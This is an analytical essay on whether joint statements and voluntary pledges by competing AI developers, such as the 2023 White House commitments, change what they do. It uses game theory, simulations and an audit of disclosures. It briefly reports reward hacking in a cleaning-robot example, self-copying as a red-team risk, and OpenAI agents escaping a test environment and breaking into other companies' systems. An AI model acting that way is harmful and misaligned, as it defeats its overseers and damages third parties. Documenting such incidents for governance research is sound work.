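# Do joint statements by rival AI developers change what those developers do?

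## What rival AI developers have signed together since 2015

The companies that build the most capable AI systems compete for customers, researchers and investment, but since 2015 they have occasionally signed or published documents together, including open letters, lists of principles, commitments negotiated with a government, announcements of shared organisations, and research papers. A joint statement is any text that two or more competing AI developers, or their leaders or researchers, sign or publish together. A pledge is a joint statement in which the signers promise to do something or refrain from doing it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes a recent example, a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits that leaders of six companies signed with President Donald Trump on 29 September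 2026.

It is fairly easy to check whether signatories later did what they said they would, but harder to tell whether they did it because they had signed. Suppose a company promises to test its next model for dangerous abilities, and then tests it. That is follow-through, whatever caused it. But the company may have planned the tests before anyone drafted the promise, or its customers or a regulator abroad may have insisted on them. The effect of the pledge is only the part of the follow-through that would not have happened without it, and nobody can observe what a company would have done had it not signed.

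Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the 2026 accord, or had promised them before. Much the same is true of the commitments that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023, which included testing models and publishing their limitations. Three developers, including OpenAI, had recommended both practices to the whole industry in June 2022. A company that already intends to do something can promise it without changing its plans, so the companies most willing to sign may be the ones that the promise changes least. It is also possible to underestimate a promise's effect, because a company that keeps half of it looks like a failure even if it would have done nothing otherwise.

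### Five types of joint statement

Joint statements fall into five types: shared opinions, co-authored papers, general principles, joint organisations and promises of specific acts. What counts as follow-through depends on what the signers took on, which varies a good deal between types.

Some joint statements express a shared opinion without committing the signers to do anything. One is *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an open letter hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It recommends more research on making AI systems reliable and beneficial to society, and an attached document gives examples of such research. According to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, more than 70 scientists and safety researchers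 had signed by 11 January 2015. The institute's count has since passed 11,000. People from rival AI developers signed as individuals. The early names included all three co-founders of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google owned, and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, also signed, as did senior people at Microsoft and IBM.

The best-known shared opinion is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released on 30 May 2023. Its signers held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signers and noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry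 Leaders Warn* reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. It is hard to say what would count as following through, because the signers did not specify whose priority the risk should be or what giving it priority would involve. A company could claim to be acting consistently with the sentence whether it slowed down or raced to build a safer system first.

Both texts list job titles beside the names, which makes them look more corporate than they are. Mustafa Suleyman signed the first in 2015 as a co-founder of DeepMind and the second, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, in 2023 as chief executive of Inflection AI, a competitor. Ilya Sutskever signed the first as a Google researcher and the second as chief scientist of OpenAI. Each man's signature was personal and remained his when he changed employers. It bound neither the old employer nor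 the new one, although a chief executive who has signed is in a better position than a staff researcher to make the company act accordingly.

A co-authored paper asks even less of the employers, since researchers write papers with colleagues elsewhere as a matter of course. The early example is from June 2016. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed five research problems concerning accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design. Three of the six authors worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group, and one at OpenAI; the other two, at Stanford and Berkeley, had signed the 2015 letter as students. They explained the problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

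- It may knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean (negative side effects).
- It may switch off its own vision so as to find no mess (reward hacking, meaning that a system scores well while defeating the purpose of the score).
- It has to learn what to throw away even though people can check its choices only occasionally (scalable oversight).
- It must not try out a wet mop on an electrical socket (safe exploration).
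- Habits it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed experiments on each problem it described, but promised nothing on behalf of Google or OpenAI. To judge whether a paper like this changed what developers did, we should therefore look at whether laboratories took up the research and used the results.

General principles go further by telling developers how to behave, though they don't say what would count as a breach. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists 23 principles that came out of a conference in California in January 2017. One of them, "Race Avoidance", bears directly on rivals: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." The list defines neither corner-cutting nor cooperation. According to the Future of Life Institute's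 *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers surveyed participants beforehand, had small groups revise the wording at the conference, then surveyed everyone again and kept only principles that at least 90% supported. That threshold may explain some of the vagueness, since it presumably favours wording that few people object to. Even so, one signer, the University of Washington computer scientist Dan Weld, said that he agreed with the principle against assuming upper limits on future AI but that it bothered him because he took it to imply an imminent danger. Like the signers of the 2015 letter, those who endorsed the Asilomar list, including IBM researchers, did so as individuals.

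The second set of principles came from three companies that sold access to large language models (systems trained on text that can write and answer questions). On 2 June 2022, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs issued a joint recommendation for deploying these models. *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) advised providers to publish rules of use and enforce them, for instance by filtering content or approving applications before launch. It also advised them to evaluate models thoroughly, document known weaknesses, and hold high standards for the working conditions of people who review model outputs. Some of this is specific enough to check, but the companies presented it as advice, set no deadline, and expected it "to change significantly over time". Anthropic, Google and Microsoft supplied approving quotations for the same page but did not sign the recommendation.

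Rival developers have founded joint organisations, which outlast the announcement and need money and staff. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Outsiders can easily see that these organisations exist and who belongs to them, but it is harder to see what the members do differently as a result.

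The remaining type is the pledge, a promise of specific acts, and it is the only type that a signatory can strictly be said to keep or break. In 2018, Google DeepMind and many individuals pledged to have no part in lethal autonomous weapons. The White House commitments of 2023 are much more detailed, and because companies signed them as companies, the company itself is responsible if it fails to act on them.

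### The White House commitments of 2023

Sixteen companies signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in three rounds. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archived copy of the government's announcement, lists the seven that signed first, on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple joined on 26 July 2024, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024).

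The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), limits any commitment that mentions particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and its examples of that frontier include OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, so the frontier keeps moving, and it is unclear whether the July limit moves with it. If "current" means July 2023, these commitments cover practically every leading model since. If it means the date of each release, they cover only models more powerful than everything already on the market. The second-round text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead puts a model in scope if it is more powerful than the signing company's own best. The July wording might not have covered any models from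 a firm like Adobe or Salesforce, which was not competing to build the most powerful general model.

The eight commitments come under three headings: safety, security and trust. They differ widely in what an outsider can check.

Companies promised, first, to red-team their models, which means having people deliberately attack a model to find out what harm it can do. Their own staff and independent experts would do this for every major public release within scope. The risks to be tested included bias and a model's ability to help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, control physical systems, and copy itself. Outsiders can partly check whether companies keep this promise. When a government institute or an independent group tests a model, often before its release, it can confirm that the testing took place. But often only the testers and the company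 know how much time and access the testers had, and how hard they tried. Government involvement does not guarantee openness either. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements under which the US government would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Three months later, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework it would use to vet frontier models.

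The second commitment is to "work toward" sharing information about risks with other companies and governments, and to establish or join a forum for developing common standards. Anyone can verify which companies belong to a forum, but outsiders mostly cannot see what members tell one another there or whether they share it early enough to be useful.

The third commitment is to protect model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, because a thief who copies them can run the model. Companies promised to restrict access to employees whose jobs require it, to watch for insider threats, and to store unreleased weights securely. This is the hardest of the eight commitments to check, because a company that fully described its defences would be helping attackers, and the clearest evidence of failure is a theft that becomes public. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the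 White House?* (2025) scored the sixteen companies on what they had disclosed. Their average on this commitment was 17%, and eleven of them scored zero. Because the scores measure only disclosure, a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would also score zero.

The fourth commitment, to reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses, is among the easiest to check. A bounty programme has to be public to work, so a researcher can read its terms and see whether it covers unsafe behaviour by a model or only ordinary software bugs.

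The fifth commitment, on marking AI-generated sound and images, can be tested directly by generating an image and looking for the watermark or for data recording its origin. Companies also promised tools for determining whether their own system had made a given piece of content. The commitment does not cover text or the default voices of AI assistants. The duty to mark content applies to systems introduced "after the watermarking system is developed", but there is no date by which a company must develop one.

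Under the sixth commitment, companies publish a report for each significant new public release within scope, covering the safety evaluations they ran, the model's limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Developers usually publish this as a model card, which some call a system card. Outsiders can check whether the report exists, when it was published and which headings it includes, but they can't check whether it is complete, because the company chooses which results to include and the commitment allows it to withhold findings on dangerous capabilities where publication would be irresponsible.

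The last two commitments are to "prioritize" research on societal risks, including bias and privacy, and to develop frontier systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer. Outsiders can count papers and projects, but without a required budget or minimum, the count shows little about whether a company has kept its commitments. Any large AI company would probably meet the eighth, since most would want to sell systems for medicine or cybersecurity anyway.

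In its press summary, the government said that companies would carry out internal and external security testing of "their AI systems before their release", leaving out the signed text's restriction to more powerful models. A company that released a smaller model with no outside testing might therefore disappoint someone who had read only the announcement without breaking the promise it signed. The second-round text is softer in places than the first. It requires red-teaming to address the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and information sharing must be consistent with privacy law and contracts. Neither version names a penalty. The Associated Press, in *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree* (2023), noted on the day of the first signing that the commitments did not settle who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The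 commitments were to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. OpenAI also reprinted the whole list on its own website in *Moving AI governance forward*.

Later pledges overlap with the White House pledge, which makes it even harder to tell what caused a company's actions. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, nine of them also White House signatories, promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In the same text, the companies also reaffirmed close versions of all eight White House items (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). When one of the nine published a model card in 2025, it had therefore already promised to do so twice, and readers cannot tell from the card alone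 whether either promise was the reason.

### The main statements in order

Of these eleven statements, only the Seoul commitments are known to have had a deadline.

| Date | Statement | Type | Who signed, and in what capacity | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Open letter on research priorities | Shared opinion | Individuals, including DeepMind's founders and staff of Google, Facebook, Microsoft and IBM | None |
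| June 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Co-authored paper | Six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley | None |
| September 2016 | Partnership on AI | Joint organisation | Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft, as companies | None |
| January 2017 | Asilomar principles | General principles | Individuals | None |
| July 2018 | Pledge on lethal autonomous weapons | Promise of specific acts | Google DeepMind and other organisations; many individuals | None |
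| June 2022 | Joint recommendation on deploying language models | General principles | Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, as companies | None |
| May 2023 | Statement on extinction risk | Shared opinion | Individuals, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | None |
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Promise of specific acts | Seven companies; eight more in September 2023; Apple in July 2024 | None; in force until regulation replaces them |
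| July 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | Joint organisation | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as companies | None |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Promise of specific acts | Sixteen companies | Safety framework by the summit in France, February 2025 |
| September 2026 | White House accord | Promise of specific acts | Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, for their companies | Rugaber and colleagues mention none |

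## How a promise without penalties could change behaviour

The White House commitments name no penalty for a company that breaks them. Economists call such a message cheap talk, meaning that it costs nothing to send and carries no penalty if false. A costly signal is an act that is believable because it would be too expensive for a company that did not mean it. Whether cheap talk can also influence a competitor depends largely on what a company would gain by breaking its word while its rivals kept theirs, as two small games show.

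### Two laboratories and a safety step

Suppose two labs are each about to release a model. Each must decide whether to keep or skip a safety step, such as a month of testing, without knowing the other's decision. The table gives the payoff to one lab, in arbitrary units that cover profit, reputation and anything else its leaders care about. The same payoffs apply to the other lab.

| | Rival keeps the step | Rival skips it |
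|---|---|---|
| Lab keeps the step | 10 | 3 |
| Lab skips the step | 12 in the prisoner's dilemma, 9 in the stag hunt | 5 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab does better by skipping the step whether it expects its rival to keep it (12 rather than 10) or skip it (5 rather than 3). Both labs therefore skip it and get 5 each, although they would get 10 each if both kept it. Signing a pledge beforehand doesn't change this if the payoffs stay the same, because a lab that trusts its rival to keep the pledge still does better by skipping the step and getting 12.

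A lab may do better by keeping the step if outsiders might notice that it was skipped. Let q be the probability that someone detects the skipped step, and L what the lab then loses. On average, a lab that skips the step earns 12 − qL if its rival keeps it and 5 − qL if its rival also skips. In both cases, keeping the step is at least as good as skipping it once qL is at least 2. If q is 0.2, the loss must be at least 10, which is as much as a lab earns when both keep the step. If q is 0.8, a loss of 2.5 is enough.

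This loss can come from customers leaving or researchers resigning, without a court imposing it. A pledge without a penalty clause could therefore matter even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided that it raises the chance of exposure, q, or the resulting loss, L. Suppose a lab that has promised nothing runs a 20% risk of exposure if it skips the step, and would lose 6 if exposed. The expected loss of 1.2 does not deter it. If the lab signs a pledge, journalists know what to look for and skipping the step breaks a promise, so the risk rises to 30% and the loss to 8. The expected loss is now 2.4, which is enough to make the lab keep the step. If this is right, promises should work best where outsiders can check whether they are kept. For a practice such as protecting model weights, where the chance of detection might be 2%, the loss would have to be 100 to deter the lab.

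The stag hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. Here a lab that skips the step alone gets 9, perhaps because an accident at one lab would hurt both. Each lab now prefers to keep the step if it is sure its rival will, and to skip it if it is sure its rival will skip. If a lab is unsure and gives probability p to its rival keeping the step, keeping is worth 10p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 7p, and skipping is worth 9p + 5(1 − p), or 5 + 4p. Keeping is therefore better when p is above 2/3. A lab that thinks its rival is equally likely to keep or skip will skip, expecting 7 rather than 6.5. If a joint statement raises its confidence to 75%, it will keep the step without any threat of a penalty, because it expects 8.25 from keeping and 8 from skipping.

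A lab that intends to skip the step would sign as readily as an honest lab, because it gets 9 rather than 5 if its rival keeps the step. The signature is therefore not in itself evidence of intent. But a lab that expects others to believe its signature and act on it has no reason to break its promise. Belief sustains itself once established, but a promise without penalties cannot guarantee that anyone will believe it in the first place.

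A costly signal may help at that point. In the stag hunt, it can work even if every lab gives up the same amount to send it. If both labs would otherwise skip the step and get 5, persuading the rival to keep it is worth 5 to a lab that will also keep it, but only 4 to a lab that will not, so only a sincere lab would give up 4.5 to be believed. This fails in the prisoner's dilemma, because an insincere lab gains 7 by persuading its rival and would give up more than a sincere one. The signal there has to make a lab that skips the step lose more than a lab that keeps it. Admitting inspectors is a good candidate, since they will find nothing missing at a lab that keeps the step, and they also raise q.

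In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. This was only a promise, but in November Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that work with such evaluators had begun. His call for the whole industry to slow down is a weaker signal. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, as Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, and a general slowdown might preserve its lead. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) answered that it makes such sacrifices only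 some of the time.

### Which game real developers are in

This situation is usually called a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the label to a petition in which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international means of slowing AI development. The petition, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes each company as "under intense competitive pressure" not to act alone. The same pressure exists in a stag hunt, because a developer that keeps the promise alone gets a payoff of 3 in both games. To tell which game the companies are in, we would need to know what each would do once all the others had slowed down, and the petition doesn't include that.

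In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so" (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Taken literally, Hassabis's answer describes a stag hunt. But the head of a company in a prisoner's dilemma would have reason to give the same answer, because the company stands to gain from its rivals' restraint.

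Which game the developers are playing may also depend on how dangerous the technology is. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, models a race to build superhuman AI. Let W be the value of winning safely, D the size of the loss if the winner's system causes a catastrophe, and d the probability that it does. If both sides pause, each gets zero. A side that races while the other pauses expects (1 − d)W − dD, which is below zero once d exceeds W/(W + D). Above that threshold, the race is a stag hunt. The threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 50% if they are equally large. One reader objected that a leader who expects advanced AI to defeat ageing may value winning enormously, which raises the threshold. The calculation also assumes that pausing itself causes no loss.

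The effect of a pledge also depends on what it requires. *GT-HarmBench (2026)*, a set of test scenarios for AI models, classes capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. The designers chose these classes rather than measuring them, but the same companies plausibly face different games over different promises. A company gives up little by publishing a model card when everyone else does too, but it may be strongly tempted to cheat on a promise to delay its next model by six months.

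A fuller model supports the idea that both games can arise from the same competition. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change the speed of their development at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of it, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits permanently. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number that summarises how much the risk of disaster reduces the value of racing:

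- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and lasting joint restraint is not.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and restraint are both stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, restraint is stable and a race by both firms is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. In Fudenberg and Koh's example at 0.9, both firms would prefer restraint, but if the leader slows down and its rival never does, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit instead of 0.3448. That loss of about 1.5% is enough to keep the race going. Their firms make no promises, but a believed statement would have the most effect in the middle range, because below it a firm would gain by breaking the agreement, and above it the danger itself prevents a permanent race.

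This reasoning applies to two firms that could both sign. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted a US Treasury official's objection to a pause: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". A pledge among American companies does not change what they expect of a competitor outside it, and if that competitor is close enough behind, their confidence in one another may have little effect on what they do.

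### What makes restraint easier

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), by three researchers at OpenAI, lists five conditions under which AI companies might cooperate: high trust, a large shared gain from cooperating, low exposure for a company that cooperates when others do not, little advantage in exploiting others, and a large shared loss if nobody cooperates. Trust corresponds to p in the stag hunt above, and the other four to the four payoffs. Changing any one of these payoffs by one point in favour of cooperation lowers the confidence a lab needs from two-thirds to one-half. This happens if the payoff is 11 instead of 10 for mutual keeping, 4 instead of 3 for the lone keeper, 8 instead of 9 for the lone skipper, or 4 instead of 5 for mutual skipping.

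A joint statement could help in ways other than asserting good intentions. Askell and colleagues proposed correcting misconceptions about rivals, sharing research problems, opening development to oversight, and rewarding companies that meet standards. They doubted that the market alone would provide those rewards, because customers can't easily judge the safety of a complex system and some of the harm falls on people who never bought it. They assumed, as a worst case, that companies are driven purely by profit, but warned that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

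The older model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) suggests how much rivalry might matter. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level. Enmity (e) ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses safety μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%; with five teams it is 80%. If the two teams' enmity is halved, they choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. Signatories of joint statements profess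 to do all three, but the model does not show that signing reduces enmity.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In this model, too, more competitors make matters worse. Past a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching their goal has negative expected value. Devices that commit firms to a course of action improve welfare in some of the settings examined, but not all.

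A pledge benefits more from revealing whether a company is keeping its word than from revealing how far ahead it is. In the two-team example from Armstrong and colleagues, the chance of disaster rises from one-half to two-thirds when the teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close competitor cuts corners. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy undermines restraint. If a firm can hide its internal models for six months, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, a firm that cheats gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. In the middle range of risk, and provided the danger cannot rise too high, restraint survives only if the period of concealment is short enough. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten it. The two findings on openness conflict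 less than they seem to, because Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot react to cheating.

Even quick detection of a rival's decision to stop can make an early stop less likely. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each suspect the other may never stop. With low trust, both race until disaster. With intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both stable outcomes. With high trust, two firms willing to stop almost certainly do. But if a firm can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped, it may prefer to wait and stop second. At intermediate trust, faster detection can therefore rule out an early stop, although even faster detection can make it possible again. This is a reason for a joint statement to set a common date for stopping.

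*Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as writing that he expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards. A remark like this binds nobody, and its main effect, if any, would be on what other laboratories expect.

### Simulated pledges and an experiment

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) simulates the act of pledging, which the models so far leave out. Two developers race for about 100 rounds towards a prize of 10,000. In each round a developer either takes precautions, which costs 1 and moves it forward one step, or skips them, which costs nothing and moves it forward 1.5 steps. A developer that wins by skipping precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything. The pairs come from a population of 100 developers,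 who tend to copy whichever strategy is doing well.

Without pledges, developers' behaviour depends on the probability of disaster. If it is below one-third, skipping precautions is best for developers both individually and as a group. Above about 78%, safe development prevails. In between, the group would do better if everyone took precautions, but imitation leads most developers to skip them.

Han and colleagues then let each pair agree to be safe before racing. The pledge was voluntary and took effect only if both developers agreed. If one broke it, its rival or an outside institution could slow it down, though a rival that did so also slowed itself. When disaster was unlikely, developers that openly declined to pledge and took risks did best. When the risk was in the lower part of the middle range, the winning strategy was to pledge, keep the pledge, punish developers that broke theirs,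 and skip precautions when racing anyone who would not pledge. At higher risks, developers that were safe without any pledge took over. The pledges reduced unsafe development where it was a problem, without discouraging risks that benefited the group.

This work does not support promises without penalties. In the main simulations, the sanction cut a cheat's speed from 1.5 steps to 0.5, half that of a safe developer, and every violation was detected. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher just as much, some developers that signed and then skipped precautions survived. The measure of group welfare also leaves out the public, because a disaster in the model harms only the developer that took the risk. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory (2022)*, a later account of this line of work, acknowledges another simplification, that developers can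 only be wholly safe or wholly unsafe.

People play such races less neatly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants in a similar game of at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which puts language models into the same race, explains that the unsafe choice earns a player more in every round whatever the other player does, but the player may lose everything at the end. The experimenters set the maximum risk of that loss at 10%, 60% or 90%. They expected more caution at 90% than at 60% but found no difference. Participants' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either.

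In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had made one, among players who were level in the race and had just played safe. Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original hypotheses had failed, so the findings need to be replicated. They fit the idea that people hold back when they see others hold back. But only the level of risk varied between groups, so the experiment did not test whether a promise would make players more careful.

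### Four explanations when conduct matches a promise

Suppose a company promises to publish a safety report with each major model, and then does so every time. Its record has at least four possible explanations, and only one is that the pledge changed its behaviour.

The company may have been publishing such reports before it signed, which dated documents would show fairly easily. Even so, the pledge could have an effect by stopping the company from abandoning a practice it had begun for other reasons. To test this, researchers would need to compare whether companies that signed and companies that never signed kept publishing when it became inconvenient, for instance when a rival released a competing model early.

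A company may also have signed because it was already about to start publishing reports. This is harder to rule out, because the reports would appear after the signature whether or not the pledge caused them. Budgets, job advertisements or draft policies from before the invitation to sign would help show whether the company already had such plans. It would be even better to study a group of companies whose opportunity to sign had nothing to do with their willingness. The White House's second group, which signed less than eight weeks after the first, is a poor comparison because it included companies like Adobe and Salesforce that were in a different business, and because eight weeks is too short to observe many releases.

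A third factor may have caused both the statement and the conduct. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. According to Axios, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training and that the company had helped shape the wording of the employees' petition. If that petition had promised a slowdown, the pause would have looked like a result of the promise. A new law, pressure from customers or recruitment could have the same effect. Amodei says that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. He is not a neutral witness, but if he is right, practices can spread between rivals without a pledge. To separate the effect of a pledge from these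 other causes, researchers need to compare signatories with companies that faced the same law, incident or customers but did not sign. It also helps if the pledge and the law require slightly different things, because the details of a company's reports may then show which it was following.

Finally, the pledge itself may have caused the change. If so, signatories should change more than similar companies that did not sign, and they should do so after signing. Suppose the share of signatories publishing reports rises from 40% to 70%, while the share of comparable non-signatories rises from 30% to 50%. The pledge could then account for at most 10 of the 30 points, assuming that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Researchers have made such comparisons for pledges in other industries. The evidence would be stronger if signatories improved on what they had promised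 but not on similar practices that the pledge left out. An internal record of someone delaying a release because of the pledge would strengthen it further.

The two games also predict different patterns among companies that respond to a pledge. If the companies fear exposure, they are likely to keep the promises that outsiders can check and do poorly on the rest. If they are relying on one another's restraint, they are likely to keep even promises that only rivals can observe, but to abandon their promises soon after one company visibly stops keeping its own.

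## Scoring companies' published documents against their promises

One way to check whether companies kept a pledge is to turn it into a checklist and search each signatory's publications for evidence on every item. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, October 2025) applies this method to all sixteen signatories of the White House commitments. Other researchers grade AI companies on their transparency, the content of their safety frameworks or their safety practices in general. Those grades are less direct evidence about any one pledge, but some cover later years and companies that never signed.

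### From eight commitments to thirty marks

The White House text does not specify how much a company must do to keep each promise. The four auditors therefore divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, with two to seven for each commitment, and tied every indicator to an excerpt from the signed text. For red-teaming, they checked whether the company attacked its own models, whether it brought in outsiders to do so, and whether the tests covered all the risks that the text lists. Where the wording was vague, the auditors had to set their own standard. For example, companies had promised to empower their trust and safety teams, which deal with abuse of a product. A company met this indicator only if it identified such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act.

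The auditors scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, giving 480 marks of 1 or 0. They considered only evidence that the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, such as research papers, model cards, usage policies, blog posts and bug bounty terms, and excluded news reports, leaks and outside analyses. They collected key documents by hand, used the AI search service Perplexity to find more, and read the sources it returned. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they judged the company's flagship. They gave a 1 if they found sufficient public evidence and a 0 if they did not, whether the company had done nothing or had published nothing about what it did.

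Two of the auditors marked everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 marks, or 75.6%. All four then discussed and settled the rest. A company's score is the percentage of the 30 marks it earned, so OpenAI, with 25, scored 83.3%. Because every mark counts equally, public reporting, with seven indicators, has 3.5 times the weight of bug bounties, with two.

### Which companies and promises scored well

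Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%) came after OpenAI, followed by Amazon and Meta (both 66.7%). The other ten companies ranged from IBM, at 53.3%, down to Apple, at 13.3%. Different versions of the audit give overall averages between 52% and 54%. The published conference version has 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its results. The 53.3% figure matches the individual marks, since companies earned 256 out of 480.

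Apple signed in July 2024, five months before the cut-off, while every other company had at least fifteen months. Companies that signed in the first round averaged 69.0% and those in the second round 44.6%. The auditors suggest that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. That group was Inflection and the six companies in the Frontier Model Forum at the end of 2024. The six averaged 74.4%, but Inflection scored 36.7%, no better than Adobe or Stability AI, which signed two months later. A likelier explanation for the first group's higher average is that the six large developers had more staff to test models and write up the results.

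The differences between promises are just as large. The table uses the individual marks in the full version of the audit.

| Commitment | Average score | Indicator that most companies met | Indicator that fewest companies met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Marking images (15 of 16) | Marking sound (14) |
| Public reporting | 64% | Describing what the model can do (16) | Reporting safety evaluations (5) |
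| Research on societal risks | 55% | Safety research (12) | Empowering trust and safety teams (2) |
| Information sharing | 53% | Joining a forum (16) | Sharing information with government (2) |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Testing by outsiders (8) | Covering every listed risk (2) |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | Supporting research (9) | Helping citizens understand AI (0) |
| Rewards for reporting weaknesses | 34% | Adding AI to an existing bug bounty (7) | Setting up bounties or contests (4) |
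| Protecting model weights | 17% | Secure storage (4) | Detecting insider threats (1) |

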